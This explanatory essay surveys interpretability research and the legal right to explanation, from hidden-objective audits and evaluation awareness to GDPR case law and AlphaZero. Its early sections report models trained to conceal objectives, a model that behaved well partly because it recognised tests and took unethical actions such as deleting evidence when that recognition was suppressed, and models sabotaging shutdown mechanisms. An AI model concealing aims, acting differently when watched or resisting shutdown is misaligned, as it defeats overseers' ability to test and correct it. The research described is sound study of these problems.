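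Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. The invented documents described the objective in plain English, so the model had learned words for it, and some descriptions named the Oxford study. A fault that arises by accident may not correspond to any familiar phrase. But the researchers had also trained this model to conceal its objective, which should make it harder to find than an accidental fault. A hospital tag on an X-ray is surely easier to see than most natural cues, so the failure of saliency maps to reveal one reliably is more informative than a success would have been.

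Another limitation of the auditing game is that its only target was a faulty model, so the results don't show how often an auditor using the new method would report a hidden objective in a sound model.

### Natural faults and invented details

Anthropic has also used the method on faults that nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. The descriptions referred to the user's supposed native language long before the model began to answer in it, sometimes before the text contained any plausible clue. Researchers therefore suspected that somebody had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples.

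This is a good example of fault finding because the descriptions suggested a cause and the researchers confirmed it independently. It doesn't show that the method was necessary, since nobody compared it with other approaches, and an engineer who searched for training examples with mismatched languages would have found the same data.

A second case shows how easily a description could support a false accusation. Researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, and some of the descriptions referred to deception. These references appeared only when the model gave its answer, not before, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive anyone. A separate method, which traces the influence of individual features, indicated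 that the model had computed 491 before using the calculator and relied mainly on that result.

The descriptions often contain false details. For example, one described a text about Korean historical records as mentioning a specific Korean chronicle that did not appear in it. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims repeated over several neighbouring words were more reliable than isolated ones. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, so more training of this kind probably won't remove them.

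A claim about what the model is "thinking" is much harder to check than a claim about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. The rules that identify reliable claims about texts may not work for claims about the model's thinking. Anthropic's researchers therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes and look for independent evidence before they trust a finding.

The method also takes a lot of computation. It produces around 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each activation, so an auditor can't practically apply it to every part of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. She has to choose which parts to examine, and may miss a fault in the rest. Anthropic developed the method and tested it on its own models, but has released the code and versions for several open models, so other researchers can check how well it works.

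### When a model recognizes a test

A safety test can mislead if the model behaves well only because it recognizes the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, often wrote in its answers that a scenario looked like a test. In one set of 100 invented scenarios, the model could benefit by acting unethically, such as by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. It mentioned being tested more than 80% of the time and never took the unethical action.

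Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* investigates whether the good behaviour depended on this recognition. The researchers identified 14 patterns of internal activity that seemed related to it. Ten were sparse-autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". They found the other four by comparing the model's activity on pairs of prompts, such as one describing a test and one describing an ordinary conversation. They then suppressed each pattern in turn and ran the scenarios again.

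The model less often mentioned that it was being tested, whichever pattern they suppressed. When they suppressed some of the patterns, it also began to take unethical actions, in at most 8% to 9% of scenarios. The table gives the results for three sets of tests.

| Test | Mentioned being tested | Unethical actions, normal model | Unethical actions, patterns suppressed | Older model (Claude Sonnet 4) |
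|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9% | About 11% |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not reported |

The increase from 0% to about 8% is the largest effect among the 14 patterns, and most of the others produced between 0% and 5%. Suppressing ten randomly chosen features of the same strength led to no unethical actions, so it is unlikely that just any disturbance of the model would have had this effect. That comparison works best for the sparse-autoencoder features, because the strength of the other four patterns varied.

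Two other explanations remain possible. A pattern might combine recognition of tests with something that supports ethical behaviour, so that suppressing it weakened both. Suppression might also have impaired the model's reasoning. In one scenario the model deleted the incriminating files without discussing whether it should, which was unusual for it, and Anthropic suggests it may simply have been taking every available action. Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognizing tests, but also that the model had really improved, since even under suppression it did no worse than its predecessor.

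Researchers could suspect this problem without looking inside the model, because its answers mentioned it. Looking inside let them estimate experimentally how much the recognition mattered. They could instead make the scenarios more realistic and see whether behaviour changes, which doesn't alter the model but works only if the scenarios are realistic enough.

Natural language autoencoders address the harder case, in which a model recognizes a test without mentioning it. Researchers sampled 50 points from each of a model's answers and counted the answer if the autoencoder's description of any point referred to a test. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.6 recognized the test in 16% of coding tasks that offered a chance to take destructive actions, though it never said in those tasks that it was being tested. It also recognized the test in 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding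 benchmark. The figure for ordinary conversations was below 1%.

Nobody can directly observe whether a model has recognized a test, so these figures can't be checked against a ground truth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. It generally fell when they rewrote test questions to sound more like real requests, though some of the differences were small enough to be chance. It also rose when they strengthened internal activity associated with being tested, and fell when they weakened it.

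These checks support comparisons between tests, but they don't show that the percentages themselves are accurate. An answer counts if any one of 50 descriptions mentions a test, so the result is very sensitive to errors. If each description had a one in a thousand chance of mentioning a test by mistake, and the errors were independent, about 5% of answers would count through error alone. The measure can also be too low. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer, the measure detected recognition of the test less often than the model openly expressed it.

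### An apparent fault with a simpler explanation

Sometimes the fault is real but people have misunderstood it. Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, reported that some language models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism so they could finish a set of maths problems. One interpretation was that the models valued their own survival. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined this behaviour in a similar environment, mainly in the company's own Gemini 2.5 Pro.

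The model had to keep requesting maths problems and then submit all its answers. Partway through, it received a message that its next request would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted the model as complying only if it made that request immediately. When the original instructions included allowing a shutdown, it complied in 84% of 1,000 runs. In the other runs, it did things such as listing files, inspecting the shutdown program or trying to disable it.

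The researchers read the reasoning that the model had written before acting, without examining the network's internal activity. Whenever the model failed to comply, this reasoning mentioned a need to complete the maths task or save its progress. This suggested that the model had two conflicting instructions, with no clear indication of which took priority. When the researchers stated that allowing the shutdown mattered more than the maths, compliance rose to 100%, and it stayed there when they added that the model would be wiped and replaced by a newer one. The same instructions also eliminated resistance in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

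A model's written reasoning may not reflect what caused its behaviour. In this case the reasoning only had to suggest a hypothesis, and the evidence came from changing the instructions and observing what the model did. This test took much less work than studying the network's activity and gave a clearer answer than many such studies do. The result supports Krishnan's point that people should compare interpretability with other ways of reaching the same goal.

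The simpler explanation has limits, because some resistance remained when Palisade also clarified the instructions in follow-up experiments. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording in its own environment and confirmed that it worked less well, which shows that the behaviour depends strongly on small differences in phrasing. The researchers still consider this a safety concern because a developer can't anticipate every conflict between instructions, but they describe it as a risk of accidents, not as evidence that a model is pursuing its own aims.

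A commenter on the post objected that the researchers had explained away the most important part. A model that resists shutdown to finish a task, the commenter argued, is using the reasoning that safety researchers have long feared, since staying in operation helps with almost any task. A clear instruction may outweigh that reasoning without removing it. Another commenter replied that avoiding shutdown to finish one assigned task differs from a general tendency towards self-preservation that training might produce, and that the experiments gave no evidence of the second. The models would behave the same way in these experiments under either interpretation. Their written reasoning doesn't settle the question either. In 89% of the runs where the forewarned model failed to comply, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle.

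## Are people owed an explanation even if it does not improve the decision?

Suppose a lender refuses someone a loan because its model predicts, correctly, that she would default. No explanation could improve that decision, yet many people would think it wrong to refuse her without giving a reason. On this view, the lender owes her reasons because the decision affects her life and she has little power over it. Measuring team accuracy can't confirm or refute that claim, since it shows only how often decisions are right. But an applicant may want reasons for several purposes, and some don't require anyone to understand the model.

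### What a refused applicant might want

The lender might score each applicant by subtracting twice her debts from her income, both in thousands of euros, and approve anyone who scores at least 20. An applicant with an income of €30,000 and recorded debts of €8,000 would score 14.

She may want to contest an error. If she really owes only €4,000, her score should be 22 and she should have the loan. To show this, she needs to know which figure the lender used and that it counted against her, but not the formula.

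A decision based on accurate records can still be wrong if the rule applied to them is wrong. An Australian government algorithm looked for welfare overpayments by assuming that people earned their income evenly across the year. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in half a year and nothing in the other half would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including the fortnights when she had no work and properly claimed benefits. To contest a debt calculated this way, people had to know something about how the algorithm worked, though a one-sentence description was enough.

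She may instead want to know what to change. The lender can tell her that she would have qualified with €3,000 less debt or €6,000 more income. Even if its model were a black box, the lender could find this out by rerunning the model with different figures, and nobody would have to understand how the model works.

Such advice is harder to give when the effect of one change depends on its size or on other facts. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) give the example of a person who takes a creature with six legs and four wings for a bee. If she is told that it has three wings, she will assume it lost one. If she is told that it has two, she may decide it is a fly. She will call it a spider only if it has eight legs and no wings. No single number describes how much wings affect her judgment, and an explanation that gives each variable one weight can similarly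 mislead a loan applicant.

Holding someone responsible mostly requires facts about people: who chose the model, how they tested it, what they knew about its faults and who can reverse its decisions. A lender could publish every line of a readable model without revealing any of this.

Respect is the hardest of these purposes to define. A lender that gives an applicant its reasons treats her as someone who can judge and respond to them. The reasons have to be the ones the lender acted on, so an invented explanation would not respect her even if it satisfied her. A lender that can't understand how its model reaches decisions can still truthfully tell her that the model's predictions have been reliable. That is a reason for using the model, but it doesn't tell her what counted against her. People can reasonably disagree about whether she is owed more than that.

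### Vredenburgh's argument for a right

In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends such a right. One of her examples is IMPACT, a model Washington, D.C. introduced to evaluate its teachers after it set out to improve its schools in 2009. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs because of it could find nobody to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher whose colleagues had been fired, asked how anyone could justify judging people by a measure they couldn't explain.

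Vredenburgh takes her account of rights from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who treats them as limits on what decision-makers may do. To justify a right, she must show that it protects an important and widespread interest from a real threat, that it does so better than the alternatives, and that nobody could reasonably reject the burdens it imposes.

She calls the interest informed self-advocacy, by which she means being able to influence the rules, plan one's life around them, and get mistakes and unfair decisions corrected. She thinks it is important enough to support a right only in institutions that have power over people who can't realistically avoid them, such as courts, welfare offices and many employers and lenders. Her argument applies equally to an opaque bureaucracy with no computers, and her opening example is Josef K., who is arrested and executed in Kafka's *The Trial* without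 learning the charge.

A critic could reply that people need only evidence of unfairness, which is easier to provide than an explanation. For example, Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was rejected every time. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest score, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, used this evidence to file a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh answers that most people don't have a father who is a lawyer. Someone rejected for a job over her credit score may not know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful one. She needs to know the employer's reasons to see what is wrong with them.

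Vredenburgh concludes that people need to know the rule and the main reasons for it to influence or contest it. To plan, they need to know the rule and have reliable information about what causes the outcome the institution cares about. Knowing those causes is different from knowing which inputs would reverse the model's output. If a model favoured people who had kept the same phone number for years, an applicant might raise her score by keeping her number, but that wouldn't help her repay a loan. Vredenburgh wants the lender to explain what makes repayment more likely. The applicant still needs to know the rule, because the model may reward only some of the ways to become a safer borrower.

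The hardest part of the argument is how to give people explanations they can use at a reasonable cost. Most people can't use a detailed explanation, a simple one may leave out what matters, and preparing a personal one for everybody would be very expensive. Vredenburgh proposes that institutions describe their rules in general terms and provide free experts to help people use them. When Indiana automated its welfare system, people who received a notice of "failure to cooperate" could no longer phone a caseworker to ask which signature was missing. An expert who sees many such cases can also notice patterns that no single applicant could. Where the stakes are high and an institution imposes harms or distributes things people are entitled to, Vredenburgh would prohibit systems so opaque that people cannot learn how to comply.

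This is a strong argument for telling people the rules even if explanations don't make the original decision more accurate, but it depends on people being able to use the explanations. Vredenburgh accepts that false explanations are useless or harmful, but for complex models she relies partly on simpler models that imitate them, which she says can be produced with few resources. Rudin's distrust of post hoc explanations applies here, since an explanation based on a simpler model may be wrong about why the lender refused someone. The free experts could also discover a good deal by comparing outcomes across applicants without interpreting the model, which is the kind of alternative Krishnan asks people to consider.

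### Would good results be enough?

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations people demand are difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems. She recommends judging the systems by their outcomes instead. Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg also oppose a general right to explanation. They accept that explanations sometimes matter but argue that such a right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, according to *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, a summary of their article by the research group MINT.

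Checking outcomes is a good way to protect groups, but it does less for individuals. Suppose an audit shows that 95% of a lender's refusals are correct. Of 1,000 refused applicants, 50 should have had loans, but no applicant can tell from the audit whether she is one of them. She needs some facts about her own case.

The philosopher Alex John London makes a related argument about medicine, where doctors prescribe many treatments because trials show that they work, often without knowing the mechanism. According to *Machine learning in medicine* (Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman, 2021), London thinks people overestimate how well doctors can explain their own expertise, which mixes anecdote, association and causal knowledge. He therefore thinks hospitals should prioritize repeated tests of a model's reliability over interpretability, which can deceive people or do harm.

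London is right that a patient can have good reason to accept a treatment that nobody fully understands. But Yoon and colleagues distinguish why a treatment works from why a doctor recommends it, and patients usually need to know the doctor's reasons to share in the decision. A doctor can explain that a drug reduced deaths in a trial of people with the same condition. If a model recommends the drug for only one of two patients with that condition, the drug trial doesn't explain why. A trial of the model would show only that following its recommendations helps on average.

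The argument also applies less well to lenders than to hospitals. Doctor and patient both want the patient to recover, and the patient can usually refuse the treatment. A lender may profit from a rule that treats some applicants unfairly, and those applicants can't refuse the lender's decision. Tests showing that the model is reliable for the lender's purposes may not address their complaint that the rule is unfair.

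### Interpretability and blame

Yoon and colleagues argue that medicine should not abandon the pursuit of greater interpretability. One of their reasons is bias, and they cite Obermeyer and colleagues, who found that a healthcare algorithm applied to millions of Americans was biased against Black patients. This example partly supports the opposing view, because Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias from large, detailed datasets without seeing inside the algorithm. Yoon and colleagues say only that access to the algorithm would have made the work easier.

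Their argument about responsibility is more original. They imagine a well-tested model that mistakes COVID-19 for a cold and sends home a patient who needs a ventilator. In one version the doctor can't interpret the model, and in the other she fully understands its faulty reasoning and follows it anyway. She seems more to blame in the second version, so interpretability affects who is responsible.

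That conclusion is correct, but it doesn't show that interpretability benefits the patient. Interpretability may just move blame from the developer to the doctor. Yoon and colleagues describe a US law that exempts much decision-support software from the testing required of medical devices if health professionals can independently review the basis for each recommendation. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, heatmaps revealed a biased model's reasoning, but clinicians still made errors by following the model. If the law assumes that clinicians will catch such faults, a developer could avoid testing by supplying explanations that don't help them do so.

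Courts have already had trouble assigning blame. In a US case that Yoon and colleagues discuss, a doctor prescribed two weight-loss drugs that a computer program had recommended, although the combination was contraindicated, and the patient died. A court ruled for both the doctor and the software company, and said that the medical expert who blamed the doctor did not know enough about programming. An appeal later succeeded. The important question was what the doctor should have known about the drugs, which she could have known without understanding the software.

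### A double standard for machines?

Human decision-makers are opaque too. A loan officer can't describe what happened in her brain, and the reasons she gives may not be the ones that led to her decision. The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people demand more transparency from machines than from one another. When people explain a decision, they mention their aims and beliefs but leave out the underlying mechanism. Zerilli and colleagues think machines should have to meet a similar practical standard. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that some situations justify a higher standard for algorithms.

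Two differences between loan officers and models support the reply in the case of loans. A model can repeat one mistake for every applicant at every branch, while an unfair loan officer affects only the people she deals with. An applicant can also question an officer and guess fairly well how she thinks, but a model may rely on a pattern that no person would consider, such as the tag on the X-rays in the earlier example.

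These differences don't justify demanding a complete account of how the model works, which most applicants couldn't use. Vredenburgh's approach handles the dispute better than directly comparing people and machines, because it starts from what the affected person needs to do. She thinks requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict as those for people, partly because computer scientists can test algorithms in ways that nobody can test officials. For example, a lender can run its model on the same applicant a thousand times with different incomes, but a loan officer couldn't repeat the judgment that many times without being influenced by the earlier ones.

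### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over decisions that rely solely on automated processing and affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless a contract makes them necessary, the law authorizes them or the person explicitly consents. If the decision is allowed because of a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. Articles 13 and 14 require organizations to tell people about automated decisions and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved", and Article 15(1)(h) lets people request the same information.

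Lawyers long disagreed about whether the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to an explanation, because the word "explanation" appears only in its preamble. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22, 2025) by recognizing "a genuine right to an explanation".

A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and claimed that the rest was a trade secret. The Austrian court saw signs that even this account was untrue, because the information CK received indicated very good credit, while the profile used to refuse her indicated that she couldn't be trusted to pay €10 a month.

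The Court of Justice ruled that an organization must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied in a concise and intelligible form, even if its model is complex. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. For a credit profile, it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

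The law therefore doesn't require an interpretable model. A lender could satisfy the standard with a black box if it ran the model with altered figures and reported the results accurately. But CK may understand an explanation without being able to check whether it is true. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had recommended giving her the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of other scores from the surrounding year so that she could verify the calculation. The Court of Justice required less, which leaves much of the checking to courts and regulators, and they can be slow. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the company broke the law, and CK was still trying to enforce that decision when the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025.

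The GDPR right covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it would usually not apply when a doctor considers a risk score and then decides for herself. This limit matters less in credit. As Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains, the Court of Justice held in 2023 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. These rules could change. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) describes a wider package of European Commission digital reforms that includes proposals to amend the GDPR.

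Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions in which a person has the final say. People can ask for an explanation if an organization uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that significantly affects them, and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization must then explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken", according to the text in RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*. The article applies only to systems listed in Annex III, which includes credit assessment and employment but excludes most medical devices. It also doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the right, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*.

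It is doubtful whether anyone can use Article 86 in December 2026. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, did not change or postpone Article 86. But it postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. Under the amendment, the Act will apply to high-risk systems already in use by that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this means that a lender probably has no duty under Article 86 yet, and may never have one for a system it leaves unchanged. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their systems stay the same.

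A court could decide that Article 86 already applies, because the amending regulation doesn't list it among the delayed provisions. In the meantime, the GDPR gives someone who was refused a loan a much firmer basis for demanding an explanation.

### Testing whether explanations serve the people affected

BEUC, a European consumer organization, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Researchers could test whether an explanation does this by making up applications, so that they know which refusals are mistaken, and giving different letters to people put in the applicants' position. The invented figures below assume that 100 of 1,000 refusals are mistaken and that reviewers decide every appeal correctly.

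| Letter to applicants | Appeals | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes left standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 110 | 20 | 80 |
| Refusal and invitation to appeal | 220 | 40 | 60 |
| Refusal and true reason | 110 | 50 | 50 |
| Refusal and convincing false reason | 50 | 5 | 95 |

The number of appeals is a poor measure because it is the same whether people receive true reasons or none. Researchers should also include a bare invitation to appeal, with no explanation, for the same reason that Lai and Tan included random heatmaps. Otherwise, they might credit an explanation with corrections that came simply from encouraging people to appeal. If real reviewers make mistakes, researchers should count how many correct refusals those reviewers overturn.

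A lender can test its advice on what to change by tracking how many of the applicants who follow it then get loans. The applicant in the first example could pay off €3,000 and reach a score of 20, but still be refused because the lender had since raised its threshold to 24, even though the explanation was true when she received it. A lender could avoid this by promising to honour its advice for a fixed period. It should also check whether people who follow the advice repay their loans, because the advice may raise their scores without making them safer borrowers.

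An explanation can agree with the model on most decisions and still fail to explain many of the refusals. Suppose a lender approves 900 of 1,000 applicants and explains its decisions with a simple rule that agrees with the model 95% of the time. All 50 disagreements could be among the 100 refused applicants, so the rule would fail to explain half the refusals. A rule that approved everyone would agree with the model 90% of the time and explain none of them. Researchers should therefore measure agreement among refused applicants, and check that the rule and the model still agree when the facts that the rule treats as decisive are changed. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that a simplified model can mislead people who don't know where it stops being accurate, and refused applicants are unlikely to know this.

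Applicants may not detect a false explanation, since people in *Critical or Compliant?* readily trusted flawed reasoning when they agreed with its conclusion. In a small experiment by Palod and colleagues, people accepted fewer wrong answers after reading arguments on both sides. The experiment used exam problems, not decisions about the participants' own lives, but it gives some reason to test refusal letters that include the evidence in the applicant's favour as well as the evidence against her.

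A lender that judged its letters by how satisfied people were or how few complained might choose the convincing false reason in the table. That reason would cut appeals by more than half but leave 95 of the 100 mistaken refusals in place.

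## Is understanding a model worth pursuing without a stated use?

An applicant who was refused a loan wants to understand the lender's model because it affected her. Researchers also study models that have harmed nobody, and they can't always say what they will do with the results. They may want to know how a model works, or hope to learn something new about the world from it. This work can take years, and it uses people and computers that could go to safety work with a clear purpose.

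### Uses that nobody foresaw

The computer scientist David Bau told the story of Venetian glassmaking when he commented on a proposal for more practical interpretability research at a 2025 workshop (Bau, *In Defense of Curiosity*, 2025). Craftsmen wanted clearer glass for cups and mirrors, and their better glass later helped make telescopes possible, though that was not their aim. As Orgad, Barez and colleagues summarize Bau's argument in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), nobody can yet predict which techniques will lead to useful insights, so researchers should also follow their curiosity.

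A stronger version of the argument is that planning for results can itself do harm. Newton and Darwin could hardly have forecast how mechanics and evolution would change the world, and a funder who wanted a benefit within ten years might have steered them towards something else. But people choose such examples in hindsight, and nobody keeps a similar list of scientists whose curiosity led nowhere, so the examples show that unplanned research can matter enormously but not how often it does.

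Interpretability has some smaller examples of findings that later proved useful. Researchers found that language models contain induction heads, parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the same word will follow it again. Orgad and colleagues report that this discovery directly influenced the design of Mamba, a newer language model, because earlier models of its type had no such mechanism. In 2021 Geva and colleagues described certain layers of a language model as a store of keys and values, without recommending any action. Other researchers later used this description to develop ways of editing a model without retraining it.

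Such cases may be unusual. Orgad and colleagues also cite a study of how other researchers use interpretability papers. It found that the papers' influence was mostly conceptual, and that most citations did not credit them with changing how anyone trains, designs or evaluates models.

### Chess ideas that grandmasters learned from a machine

The strongest example of knowledge drawn from a model comes from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, still found that they could predict many human chess concepts from its internal activity. This gave researchers a reason to search AlphaZero for concepts that people could understand but had not thought of.

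Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for them. For a given position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with inferior lines it had considered. At each step t, the network's activity is a list of numbers, which we can call z⁺ₜ for the preferred line and z⁻ₜ for an inferior one. A concept is a list of weights v, as small in total as possible, that satisfies

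v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. The weights therefore pick out something that is at least as strong throughout the preferred line as in the inferior ones, such as the activity of a player's pieces. For plans that work by avoiding something, the researchers reversed the inequality. The rule needs a margin because weights of zero would otherwise satisfy it. Keeping the total size of the weights small leaves most of them at zero, so the concept stays simple.

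Schut and colleagues then discarded most candidates. They kept a concept only if its examples improved how well another AI system that hadn't learned the concept played such positions. The concept also had to contain information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.

Four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, took part in the human test. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's calculations for them, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The scores come from the 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*.

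| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These figures and the number of puzzles each player saw imply that the four grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's calculations and 24 of 52 after. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop forward to provoke a pawn move, planning to retreat the bishop afterwards. The pawn move weakened the enemy king enough for a later queen sacrifice to work. The grandmaster had instead put the bishop on its natural square at once. That player solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying AlphaZero's calculations and two of four after. Another concept involved giving up material to gain space. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle for this concept but missed it in a later one, and apparently didn't learn the idea.

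The improvement is impressive given how strong the players were and how few examples they saw. But there was no control group, so the later puzzles may just have been easier. The players may also have learned a general lesson, such as to consider moves that look unnatural. Testing them on concepts they had not studied would have helped separate these explanations, because a general lesson should raise those scores too.

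The experiment also doesn't show how much looking inside the network contributed. The grandmasters studied moves and calculations, which AlphaZero produces anyway, and the researchers used the analysis of its internal activity to choose related positions. A second group could have studied positions chosen only because AlphaZero and strong human players disagreed about them. If that group had learned as much, players could get the same knowledge without interpretability.

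The study is still the best evidence that people can learn something new from a model's internal workings. It is weaker support for research without a stated use, because the researchers set out to teach chess players. The 2022 study supports such research better. It examined what AlphaZero had learned, and its findings encouraged a search that later produced something grandmasters could use.

### Judging research by what people can do with it

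Orgad and colleagues would judge interpretability research partly by the decisions it makes possible. They call work actionable if its findings lead someone to do something outside interpretability that they would not otherwise have done. This resembles Krishnan's challenge, since a decision that people would have made anyway doesn't count in a finding's favor.

Orgad and colleagues rate interpretability work on two scales. Concreteness is how precisely the researchers say what someone should do. A remark that a result "could inform safety research" rates low, and a full specification that an engineer could follow rates high. Validation is how well the researchers have shown that doing it helps. An untested proposal can be very concrete and have no validation. Orgad and colleagues rate the chess study high on both scales because its researchers taught the concepts to players and measured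 the results.

Their main complaint is that interpretability researchers often compare their methods only with one another. They want comparisons with ordinary alternatives, such as giving the model better instructions or training it a little more. They accept that exploratory work is necessary and don't ask every project to be useful immediately. Their best argument is that passing a practical test is evidence that a finding describes the model and is not an artefact of the analysis. This argument should also appeal to someone who cares only about knowledge.

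Curiosity may be a good reason to begin a study, but a researcher who stops at a satisfying explanation may have understood nothing, because the explanation can be an artefact of the method. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond, because it did not correct for the number of places tested. If an analysis tests 10,000 places, each with a one in a thousand chance of a false alarm, it will produce ten false alarms on average. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that several popular interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks that have random weights and have learned nothing. They recommend testing every explanation against explicit alternatives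 and measuring its uncertainty.

Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, explain why their team at Google DeepMind stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. They now want every project to be tested on a proxy task, a measurable task used to judge progress towards a goal that can't be tested directly yet. For example, researchers can't yet test whether a method will expose a future scheming model, but they can test whether it finds an aim that somebody planted in a current one. Another proxy task in the essay is predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. A proxy task is good if success on it would make the researchers believe they were closer to the goal.

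Nanda and colleagues also advise trying the simplest methods first. In their company's study of shutdown resistance, reading the model's reasoning and rewording its instructions were enough. The team still supports exploring out of curiosity, but within a time limit, and says researchers should then show that their findings help with some task. It tries to find out within about two weeks whether a direction is promising.

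### What happened with sparse autoencoders

The team reached these views partly through its own disappointment with sparse autoencoders, which it studied for much of 2024. After splitting a network's activity x into features, a sparse autoencoder uses the few active ones to build a copy of it, x̂. In a common version, training minimizes

(squared difference between x and x̂) + λ × (total strength of the features)

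The second term penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Researchers hoped each feature would stand for one recognizable idea, so that they could read any activity as a short list of ideas. They measured progress by how accurately the copy matched the original for a given number of active features.

Autoencoders were scored on how accurately they reproduced a model's internal activity. A perfect copy would have been excellent, but Nanda and colleagues point out that they could not say how much error was acceptable, or what a slightly smaller error would let anyone do. For example, if the internal sign of deception accounts for a thousandth of the variation in that activity, an autoencoder that captures 99% of the variation could miss it completely.

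Another common score could look better than it was. Researchers replaced the network's activity with the copy and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next word. Its loss, L, measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. They often reported

share of loss recovered = (L with activity set to zero − L with copy) ÷ (L with activity set to zero − L normally)

Suppose the loss is normally 2.0, rises to 2.2 with the copy, and reaches 12.0 when the activity is set to zero. The copy's score is (12.0 − 2.2) ÷ (12.0 − 2.0), or 98%. But setting the activity to zero damages the model so badly that almost any replacement would score well. If a tenfold increase in training computation lowers the loss by 0.2, the model with the copy performs only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation.

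Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders at a single layer usually reduced a language model's performance to about that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even less than a hundredth, of the computation. Nanda replied that it is hard to convert the loss into computation accurately, and that researchers did not know how to evaluate these tools.

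The team learned much more from practical tasks. The researchers had expected sparse autoencoders to improve probes, which are simple classifiers that detect something, such as a harmful request, from a model's internal activity. A probe that used only a few understandable features should have worked better on unfamiliar data, but Nanda and colleagues report that it mostly did not. Results were similarly poor for unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model.

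Sparse autoencoders also disappointed at steering, where researchers adjust a model's internal activity to change its behavior. According to Orgad and colleagues, AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, showed that prompting and further training often steer language models better than interpretability methods do. In the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, features from sparse autoencoders were no better at suppressing the model's recognition of tests than patterns found by simply contrasting pairs of prompts.

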